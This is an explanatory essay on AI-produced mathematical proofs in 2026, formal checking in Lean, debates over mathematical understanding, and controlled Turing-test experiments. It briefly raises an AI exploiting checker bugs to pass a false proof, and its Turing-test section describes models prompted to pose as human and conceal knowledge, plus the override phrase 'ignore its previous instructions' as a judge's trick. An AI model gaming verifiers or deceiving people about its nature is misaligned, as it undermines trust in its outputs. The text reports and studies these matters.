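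Until October 2026 mathematicians could exclude zeros only from slivers at the strip's edges that narrow with height. OpenAI's release contained a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip. The resulting limit on the error, about x^(7/8), is weak for small numbers. At 10¹² it is about 32 billion, nearly as many as there are primes below that number. Even so, the number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without proving the full hypothesis. The formal statement takes nine lines of Lean and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have also unpacked the argument, which sets it apart from other recent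 AI proofs.

OpenAI has indicated that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so we can infer little from the three-hour average about the resources it required. The result also did little to change expectations. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said on a podcast that month, five weeks before the full proof, that the full hypothesis was still beyond AI and that people and machines together might make further progress around 2050.

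#### Alpöge and Claude

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, but not until decades later. In 2026 he spent months on related problems with Claude. The first dated steps towards the proof are from 6 October, and he had the finished argument on 15 November, less than six weeks later.

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, the method constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a fivefold zero, there are at most 20 solutions. Proving that a zero is repeated requires differentiation. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method could not be applied directly to the original problem.

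Alpöge had two ideas for imitating it, which combined well in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work to a setting where the same combination might succeed in general. By his account, Claude then did most of the inventing. He singles out a step that concerns a sum over prime numbers up to X, for which Claude proposed linking about √X theta lifts in a chain. A theta lift is a standard operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each link plays the role of one more repeated zero. For X = 10¹² there would be about a million links. Alpöge says he has little mastery of the theory this part uses, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

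*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, describes what the chain is for. The overall argument goes as follows:

1. The theta lifts and a large amount of modern number theory give a ceiling on a sum over primes. The sum can't exceed about √x anywhere in certain long stretches, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such stretches beyond any point one cares to name.
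2. Suppose that some zero had a real part of 0.6. Its wave would grow about as fast as x^0.6 and would break through the ceiling in a late enough stretch. The same reasoning excludes every zero to the right of the centre line.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Mathematicians already understood the second and third parts well. The difficulty lies in the first, which draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine. Zador, who points out that he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the brute force the chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The breadth of the proof fits that comparison, but Deep Blue had a complete list of legal moves and no expert choosing where it should look. Alpöge chose where Claude should look, so his proof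 involved far more expert guidance than OpenAI's single-prompt results.

#### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof on Friday 20 November as 175,187 files of Lean, about 17 million lines, with no accompanying paper. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among remainders, such as the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

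Sutherland (2026) logged the first checks at MIT the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All the files compiled without errors. The theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they contained no hidden assumptions and no `sorry`. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every step, accepted each file again in a separate run. Then nanoda, a checker that other programmers wrote from scratch in a different language, checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean community certified the result with "full confidence".

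The independent checkers matter because past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs of 0 = 1, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. To get a false proof past several checkers written by different programmers, the AI would need a flaw that all of them share.

Alpöge said there was no paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable. Many news reports repeated the number. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that three days after the release Alpöge called the number a joke and said he had padded the text on purpose. The real draft is about 60,000 pages long and is also unlikely to be read.

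The Lean code was also much longer than necessary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable version has 300,000 lines. Both are shorter than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Lean's two kernels and four others accepted the 76,000-line version after a five-hour run.

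A version for human readers is taking longer. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the upper bound in the first part of the argument to thirteen hypotheses, which it takes from the Lean code without proving any of them on paper.

### Masullo's manuscript

On the day Alpöge published, a second proof appeared, written without AI by the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) describes him as a Stanford researcher who has worked for more than ten years with Brian Conrad, a leading number theorist there. Masullo may not have been based at Stanford at the time, since *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), which made the draft public, mentions a hope of bringing him there for a year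 to polish the writing.

Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page file. Conrad had been checking it for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been to show it to enough people before announcing anything, but Alpöge's release made it seem best to publish at once. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had reported problems, which they had found with the help of various AI models. Mathematicians therefore could not yet accept the proof, but it had not necessarily failed, because small gaps are common in long drafts and can often be repaired.

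Masullo worked for more than a decade on a proof about a sixtieth as long as the machine's prose draft, and experts still could not certify it after months of reading. The machine produced its version in weeks, and software certified it in a day. Much of that difference comes from the format, since software could check Masullo's proof just as quickly if someone translated it into Lean. Vakil asked readers to try this.

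### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The standard four-dimensional sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin of five-dimensional space. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one. They are smoothly the same if some such map and its inverse also have no corners or infinitely steep places.

The function y = x³ matches one line to another continuously but not smoothly. Its inverse, the cube root, takes 0.001 to 0.1 and 0.000001 to 0.01. The ratio of output to input rises from 100 to 10,000 and keeps growing closer to zero, so the inverse has no finite slope there. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses this example and adds that a different map, y = x, does match the two lines smoothly. An exotic sphere is a space that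 can be matched to the standard sphere continuously, but not smoothly by any map. According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, there are no exotic spheres in four dimensions.

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing exotic spheres. Nobody can try every map between two spaces, so the usual way to prove that they aren't equivalent is to find an invariant that differs between them. An invariant is something that is the same for any two equivalent spaces. For surfaces, one invariant is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 and a picture frame with mitred joints gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, so neither can be stretched into the other. That number is too crude to detect differences in smoothness. The lead paper uses a much finer invariant built from Khovanov homology, an algebraic object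 attached to knots and links.

Kim Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised the proof as the completion of a programme based on "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich some years before. The model made the programme work on a question that the inventors of lasagna modules had not been able to settle with them.

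The Lean proof uses a different argument. It shows that one particular space is exotic using a monopole count, which comes from equations in particle physics. That single counterexample disproves the conjecture, which is a claim about all such spaces. The Lean code does not cover the papers' broader theorems, such as the one that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres. Morrison joked that without a Lean proof the lasagna argument might be nonsense, then set up a public repository to write one and invited people to have their AI systems work on it.

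### Where formal checking came in

| Result, 2026 | Model | How people came to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI internal model | nine mathematicians verified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | Anthropic's Fable | direct calculation |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI internal model | written proof and Lean proof |
| 372 problems in October | OpenAI internal model | Lean for 42%, expert reading for the rest |
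| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with Alpöge | Lean alone |
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture | OpenAI internal model | Lean for one counterexample |

General language models produced all of these results, without a dedicated prover such as AlphaProof, and they wrote most of the arguments in prose. About 216 of the 372 results in the October release had no complete Lean certificate when they appeared. So the version of the old argument in which a machine proposes steps and a checker rejects the bad ones describes AlphaProof well, but not how a model produces a 62-page paper from a single prompt. Checkable answers may still have mattered during the models' training.

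A Lean proof that accompanies a paper can also be weaker evidence for the written proof than it appears. Torres describes an October 2026 study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined AI translation of written proofs into Lean. If the AI system fills gaps or changes the method, Lean may accept the result even though the written proof is wrong. The researchers show that the Lean proof that came with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is safe because Lean checked a proof of it, but readers can't rely on that check when they use a step from the paper.

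Aaronson observed on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had. The numbers are small, though. If certificates made no difference, each of the three proofs withdrawn by 10 October would have had a 58% chance of lacking one, and the chance that all three lacked one would have been about 20% (0.58³). A better reason to trust the certificates is that Lean checks every step of a proof, which no referee of a 199-page paper can be sure of having done.

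Mathematicians have to judge the results written in prose, much as people judge a Turing test, and their time is limited. Nine experts could study one disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but nobody has nine experts to spare for each of 216 papers, some of which are so badly written that experts who try to read them will give up. Checking these results could be quick and certain once somebody formalises them, but so far the models have produced proofs faster than people can read them.

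## Proving theorems and making discoveries

Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and people had already posed the problems in OpenAI's October release, so in both cases the machine started from a question that someone had thought worth asking. Whether answering such a question counts as mathematical discovery depends partly on what mathematicians want from a proof.

### What a proof is for

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston (1993) thought that the usual picture of mathematics, as definitions followed by theorems and proofs, doesn't explain where the questions come from. He preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a massive computer calculation. Thurston believed that the proof caused controversy because people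 wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that this had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

Thurston used the derivative to show what understanding involves. A derivative can be understood as the slope of a tangent, a rate of change, a set of rules such as the one that turns xⁿ into nxⁿ⁻¹, or the view of a curve through an increasingly powerful microscope. A student who knows only the rules can calculate correctly but may not see why the derivative is zero at the peak of a smooth curve.

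For a long time, people could hardly prove a hard theorem without understanding a good deal about it. The Fields medallist Ngô Bảo Châu has observed that a hard proof therefore used to signal understanding, and that it no longer does. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes a similar point about the goals of mathematics. Work on a hard problem usually also produced new techniques and people trained to use them, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress in general. Tao expects the measure to fail once AI companies aim directly at it, because they profit from achievements that they can announce. He lists what has to happen before a solution contributes fully to mathematics:

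1. A person or a machine finds a proof.
2. Referees or a proof assistant check it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
4. Other mathematicians accept the result and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the textbooks, in its most natural form and with the best proof instead of the first one.

AI has sped up finding and checking proofs much more than the other stages of mathematical work. Tao considers the textbook stage the slowest and most valuable, and notes that AI models learned their mathematics from texts it produced. He also warns that polished machine prose can be hard to learn from. Human authors tend to slow down or apologise where an argument is difficult, which shows readers where to concentrate, while a model may write every step equally smoothly.

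Tao would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear expert-level talk on it, and he considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if Lean has accepted it. He wrote this in August 2026, three months before Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and said he had little mastery of the theory behind part of it. By Tao's rule, that proof was incomplete when it was released.

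De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and deny that it is a proof in the sense that matters. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A proof is special because a reader can, in principle, check it alone and see that the theorem holds, without taking anybody's word for it.
2. A proof can do this only if people can understand it and explain it to one another.
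3. Nobody can understand the Lean derivation of the Riemann hypothesis in this way.
4. The derivation therefore doesn't do what a proof is supposed to do.

### Objections to the demand for understanding

The claim that nobody can understand the derivation may not stay true. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculates that reading the derivation's 17 million lines would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days, at 100 characters a line and 1,000 characters a minute. At the same speed, the 76,000-line version that Anthropic posted five days later would take about 16 days. Lean code is much harder to read than English, and someone could read every line without getting the idea, but one person could now feasibly go through the whole argument.

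Readers of human proofs arguably have to trust others too. Few mathematicians check the long papers they cite from other fields, and De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians rely on colleagues in practice. Someone who runs the Lean files has to trust a checking program rather than Alpöge, and Cutts describes that program as relatively simple and readable. Cutts argues that anyone who accepts Lean as reliable has to accept the result as a proof.

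That reply doesn't address every objection. A year before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a proof at all, and added, "I just don't care that that exists." His objection is about what people learn from a proof, so it would stand even if everybody were certain that the theorem was true.

It seems more sensible to separate settling whether a conjecture is true from explaining why it is true. Alpöge and Claude did the first for the Riemann hypothesis, and the difficulty of the second is not a defect in their result. Mathematicians now use the four-colour theorem without demanding a proof that one person can fully grasp, though they would still be pleased to have one.

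AI can also help explain proofs. One of the October papers proves the unique games conjecture. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two teams so that as many pairs of friends as possible are on opposite sides. The conjecture implies that it is NP-hard to guarantee a division even slightly closer to the best one than a standard method does, and it has similar implications for many other problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for two properties of a key component, it pieced them together from claims scattered through the paper.

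Moshkovitz also found something new in the paper, which introduces a strange code, a redundant way of writing down information. She thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from such "aliens". Aaronson has no doubt that if people understood the ideas in all 372 results, they could use them to do all sorts of new things. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, so he shares Thurston's goal but thinks much more highly of the results.

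The statistician Olle Häggström (2026) is suspicious of people who play down each new AI success. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, he recalls that in 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. After AI solved it, some people suggested the problem must have been easier than expected, which Häggström calls mostly "cope". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) similarly complains about people who say they will change their minds after the next breakthrough and then don't.

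Some critics discount machine proofs for combining known techniques. Häggström's *A paradigm shift in mathematics* quotes Timothy Gowers's reply that "quite a lot of perfectly good human mathematics" does the same. In May 2026, Gowers gave a model several research questions, and in under two hours it found a result that he thought would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis. The result relied heavily on an MIT student's ideas, as a thesis chapter might.

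In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians may move the goalposts by changing how much they value a proof once proofs become easy to produce. He compares them to appraisers, whom nobody would accuse of cheating if the price of gold fell after somebody discovered how to make it. This is reasonable as a decision about what mathematicians should reward, but it is not evidence about what machines can do. A critic who said in 2024 that AI could not prove the Riemann hypothesis was still wrong, even if people come to value such proofs less. The demand for understanding isn't new in any case, since Thurston was making it more than 30 years ago.

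### Riehl's tests

The mathematician Emily Riehl has tried to say in advance what would count as success. In a workshop talk, Riehl, in *Testing Artificial Mathematical Intelligence*, starts from Turing's imitation game, which today's language models arguably pass, and asks instead whether machines can do mathematics. No single test could settle this, so Riehl proposes 19, from marking homework to inventing definitions. These five concern research:

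| Test | What the machine contributes | Judges | A harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | help in refuting a conjecture | human co-authors and journal editors | finds the counterexample alone |
| Collaborator | an interesting idea for a published paper | human co-authors and journal editors | explains where the idea came from |
| Original proof | a formal proof with a readable summary | proof assistant, library maintainers, referees and editors | a proof that mathematicians find beautiful |
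| Original theorem | the statement as well as the proof | proof assistant, library maintainers, referees and editors | an interesting theorem with real applications |
| Original definition | a definition, with examples and theorems | proof assistant, library maintainers, referees and editors | an interesting conceptual advance |

Even for a proof, a proof assistant is only one of the judges, and it can't assess whether a result is interesting or beautiful. The 2026 results do best on the tests where people supply the statement. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture clearly meets the aim of the counterexample test, whoever publishes it. The October results with both a paper and a Lean certificate come close to passing the test for original proofs, but some of the papers are barely readable.

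Riehl also proposes that mathematicians should not accept a machine's text as a proof unless it comes with a formal version, a proof assistant accepts that version, and human experts have vetted both. Alpöge's release had no written proof to vet, so it did not meet this standard. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result had a written proof and a Lean proof, but the two don't correspond, so it doesn't clearly meet the standard either. Riehl accepts that high standards will make mathematicians take longer to recognise a machine as intelligent.

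### Machines that pose questions

Understanding matters for choosing questions as well as for enjoying the answers. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply send questions to an expert or a machine and use the answers.

Several groups have tried to get machines to pose research problems. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes an agent that produced 665 problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, which people then checked. It reports that many of the problems were unknown to experts and had research value, but that they were "not so exciting" and none resembled the Poincaré conjecture. Few mathematicians ever pose a problem that important, but discovery at its best has to meet that standard.

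A conjecture should also have some chance of being true. HypothesiX, the program in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), proposes conjectures, which the researchers then test for counterexamples. Only 40 distinct conjectures, or 9.52%, survived, which implies a total of about 420. The tests eliminated the rest easily and without human judgement, but they could not show which of the 40 were worth a mathematician's time. The researchers say that assessing novelty and significance often still requires people.

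*PatternMiner* (2026) is the most successful attempt so far. The system combines theoretical reasoning with a search for patterns in examples. It trains small models on mathematical data and has a language model interpret what they learned. It then looks for counterexamples to its conjectures and tries to prove those it can't refute. It went beyond answering a fixed question by formulating and proving its own conjectures related to four known problems in algebraic combinatorics. One of its results settled two conjectures that other researchers had published.

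Researchers still chose the problems, picking ones that specialists already considered interesting and that were broad enough to sharpen in many ways. When the agents got stuck, they often changed the question or restricted it to an easier special case. Human mathematicians do this too, and the hard part is judging whether the easier question is still worth answering.

Inventing concepts is a separate skill from proving theorems, and a good concept can make the proofs easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem he ranks as his second best. Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes only a few pages of ordinary algebra, so a machine that could prove anything would have saved him little of the work.

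Gangloff (2026) gives an older example in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. Some equations of the fifth degree, such as x⁵ = 2, have solutions that one can write with roots, and others, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, don't. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula of this kind exists, but no list of examples could explain which equations were solvable. Évariste Galois turned this question about formulas into one about a new kind of object, the group. He attached to each equation a group, which is a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions, and showed that a property of the group determines whether the equation is solvable.

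Gangloff contrasts this with programs such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which look for better examples of a kind of object that people have already specified. But before Turing could prove anything about computation in 1936, he had to notice that a clerk following a rulebook could be described mathematically. Gangloff suspects that a system that only recombines existing pieces could never take such a step, but says it is an open question whether current systems are limited in this way.

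The October release weakens that suspicion somewhat. The code that surprised Moshkovitz was a new object that the model invented to solve a problem. But the model still had a fixed target, as Galois had, and there is much less evidence that models can find good targets. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that around August 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown said Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. The mathematician Matt Baker expects this gap to close. His *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) predicts that AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians.

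The lack of evidence may partly reflect what companies have tried. Solving a famous problem impresses people immediately, but a new question may seem unimportant for years. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 existing problems, and nobody has reported a comparable effort to generate new questions with a model.

### Judging what is interesting

Lean can't choose even the definition of a prime number. Mathematicians don't count 1 as prime. If they did, 6 would be 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and it would no longer be true that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. They would have to add "ignoring 1" to this theorem and many others. Lean could check the theorems equally well with either definition, but the usual one is better because it makes mathematics simpler for people.

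A few researchers are trying to score such qualities. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes EvoAbstract, a method that learns to measure how interesting a concept is. Its measures worked better than hand-written ones for developing elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. This is progress since the 1970s, when Lenat's program AM used hand-written rules for the same purpose. But people worked out both subjects long ago, and a measure that leads back to known mathematics may give a low score to valuable ideas that are unfamiliar.

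The HypothesiX researchers score each conjecture by comparing it with known ones from the literature. This can show whether a conjecture resembles earlier ones, but a question that opened a new field might be unlike any of them. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) more directly studies what mathematicians find interesting, so that discovery programs can choose their results accordingly. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) explicitly aims for taste in problems, arguing that earlier systems mainly aimed to construct objects.

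There is no verifier for mathematical taste, so these methods use a model of people's judgements instead, as chatbot training does. A machine may then learn to produce work that the model rates highly but mathematicians don't.

Braverman thinks that no machine, however capable, can decide what matters to mathematicians, because that is up to them. A machine could still predict what they will decide, but that would be a broad form of social imitation, because it would have to anticipate the reactions of a whole profession whose members disagree.

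In *Turing Conjugation* (June 2026), the blogger Kevin Lacker approaches such questions by asking whether a machine can act indistinguishably from a person who has the quality in dispute. Here that person is a mathematician who chooses a problem, works on it, writes a paper and convinces established mathematicians that it is good mathematics. AI could not do all of this when he wrote, but he sees no reason in principle why it never will. Lean could help with the proof, but for the rest the machine would have to persuade people, who may take a long time to decide. Galois, for example, died in 1832, and his main paper on equations was not published until 1846.

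## Controlled Turing tests

A Turing test also depends on people's opinions, but each judge answers only one question and the experimenter knows the right answer, so the mistakes can be counted. In a controlled test, the experimenter also assigns partners at random and decides in advance which result will count as a pass.

### Tests with one partner

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with a simpler game than Turing's, in which the judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person. They let the public play online for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 with its best prompt for a person in 49.7% of games. They took ELIZA, a 1966 program with stock replies, for a person in 22%, and real people in only 66%.

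In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) repeated the game under controlled conditions with 500 paid participants, who each played one five-minute round. Judges took GPT-4 for human in 54% of games, the older GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and people in 67%. The published version (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added a replication with students, in which judges took the later GPT-4o for human in 77% of games and people in 71%.

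GPT-4 passed by Jones and Bergen's standard, which was that judges should do no better than chance at recognising it. But 50% is a poor threshold when judges talk to a single partner, because the score depends partly on how readily they call anyone human. A judge who calls everyone human, for example, would give every machine 100%. A more informative result is that judges called real people human 13 percentage points more often than they did GPT-4.

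One can estimate how GPT-4 would have done if judges had compared it directly with a person. Suppose that partners vary in how human they seem, with a bell curve of the same width for people and machines, and that judges say "human" above some threshold. The rates of 67% for people and 54% for GPT-4 then put the two curves about a third of a standard deviation apart, and a judge comparing one partner from each would pick GPT-4 about 40% of the time. The same calculation gives ELIZA 20%, close to the 23% it later scored in real three-party games.

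### The three-party games

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first results from games with two partners. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer experiment.

The first experiment had 126 psychology students, and the second had 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, who tried to convince the judge that they were human. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and opened both conversations. Players could send one message at a time, of up to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence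 and gave a reason.

In all there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in a conversation. A typical judge therefore read about four messages from each witness before deciding. The win rates were as follows:

| Machine | Students | Paid participants | Both | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
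| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 both exceed Turing's forecast of 30% even without a persona, and ELIZA comes close to it among the paid participants. The 30% mark is therefore too low to be of much use.

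### The persona prompt

Without a persona, the model received a short notice that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also got background information, including the rules of the game, a description of the screen, recent news and, for the games with students, the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture, used slang, wrote very short replies and didn't know much about the world.

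GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when it played this character. Without the character, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though it was among the strongest language models of its day.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The best of 35 combinations usually looks better than it is, because its score is partly luck. They guarded against this by testing the chosen combinations on new judges and registering their predictions beforehand, so the selection didn't inflate the 73%.

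A sceptic can still object that the prompt's writers passed the test and the model only carried out their plan. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, ELIZA included, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They concede that the models' failure without a persona is significant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

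### How to test for no difference

To pass, a machine must leave judges doing no better than guessing, which is hard to demonstrate. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the true win rate were 50%. Unsurprising results don't show that the rate is 50%, because a small experiment often misses differences that exist. If ELIZA had played only ten games, it would have had to win at most one to fall significantly below 50%. A program with a true win rate of 23% wins two or more games out of ten about 71% of the time, so ELIZA would usually have "passed".

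Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether judges could recognise a simple chatbot. If they couldn't, they were guessing or the game gave them too little to go on, and nobody could conclude anything from their failure to recognise GPT-4.5. They usually could, since ELIZA's win rate was well below 50% in both groups. The models with a persona did far better than ELIZA, which also answers the worry that people see humanity in any program that talks.

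ELIZA's failure shows that the judges could detect a large difference between a machine and a person, but they might still have missed a small one. Among students, LLaMa-3.1 with a persona won 49 of 108 games, or 45%, with a margin of error from about 36% to 55%. The students' true accuracy could therefore have been as high as 64%. A stricter method is to choose the largest difference to ignore, say five percentage points, and require the whole margin of error to fall within that distance of 50%. That takes nearly 400 games per machine even if the measured rate is exactly 50%, and no machine in these experiments played more than 254.

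Judges took GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human in 185 of 254 games, a result that random guessing would almost never produce. But the machine was still distinguishable from people, since judges who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations contained something that separated the two, and the judges misread it.

Jones and Bergen explain this by noting that judges can compare witnesses only with their own idea of how people and chatbots behave, so a machine that fits a judge's idea of a person better than the human witness does will beat the human. Real people also differ in how human they seem, and some would beat others if two of them competed. The researchers add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

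### What judges paid attention to

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into types, and a game could count under several. In 61% of games the judge made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50% the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Judges asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather, in 13%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, like the chess and arithmetic questions Turing had imagined.

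The judges' most common reasons, at 27%, concerned style, such as a typing error. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many judges could give no reason beyond a feeling.

Judges often asked about the weather or human experiences, but these questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training texts are full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. In the 2024 games with GPT-4, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, so a question can quickly become less effective. Judges in the three-party games did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, a standard trick for making a chatbot drop its role. Few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

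Some judges misjudged witnesses because they had wrong expectations of machines or people. One judge in the 2024 games was completely certain that GPT-4 was a person because it seemed to have taken a while to look up Addis Ababa, but the software had added the delay. Another was equally certain that a real person was a machine because the answers came slowly and didn't name the place where the witness had grown up. In the three-party games, some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude.

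Asking the questions seems to help judges tell people from machines, even when the questions are poor. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, asked other people and AI models to judge transcripts of earlier Turing tests. Both groups were less accurate than the original judges and did worse than chance overall.

### Why a capable model must hide what it knows

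A language model has read far more than any person, and it gives itself away if it uses what it has read. Suppose a judge asks both witnesses an obscure question that one stranger in ten can answer. There are three simple ways for the machine to play:

- It always answers correctly. In nine games out of ten the person says "no idea" and the machine doesn't, so the judge knows which is which. In the tenth both answer and the judge has to guess. The judge is right 95% of the time.
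- It answers correctly one time in ten, at random. The answers then carry no information, and the judge is right 50% of the time.
- It never knows. The judge learns something only in the one game out of ten in which the person answers, and is right 55% of the time.

Claiming not to know the answer therefore works almost as well as imitating people's ignorance perfectly, at least for obscure questions. For a question that nine people in ten can answer, such as the colour of a ripe banana, the best simple policy is to answer it. A good imitator has to know what most people know, which is knowledge about people rather than the subject of the question.

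The prompts for these experiments contained such advice. The 2024 prompt told GPT-4 not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics. That was sensible, because judges who asked about logic or mathematics in those games were right 78% of the time. In the three-party games, a witness's not knowing something an AI would know was also one of the most reliable reasons for judging that witness to be the human.

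Every theorem available to a prover helps it, but in a Turing test the same knowledge counts against a model unless the model conceals it when necessary. This helps explain why GPT-4.5 without a persona did no better than ELIZA, and why a few paragraphs of instructions made more difference than the choice between two strong models.

### Longer games and newer models

To address the objection that five minutes was too short in the first experiments, Jones and Bergen ran 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes with 205 new paid participants. The median conversation had 22 messages instead of eight. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

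GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, or 59%, which was only just significantly above chance. LLaMa-3.1 won 84 of 151, or 56%, and ELIZA won 16 of 95, or 17%. Both language models passed, but the longer games may have helped the judges a little. In the shorter games, paid participants had picked LLaMa-3.1 as the human 65% of the time and ELIZA 27%, so both scores fell by about ten points. Chance could explain either drop alone, but both are consistent with the earlier calculation that a longer conversation gives an ideal judge more evidence. Within the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages did no better.

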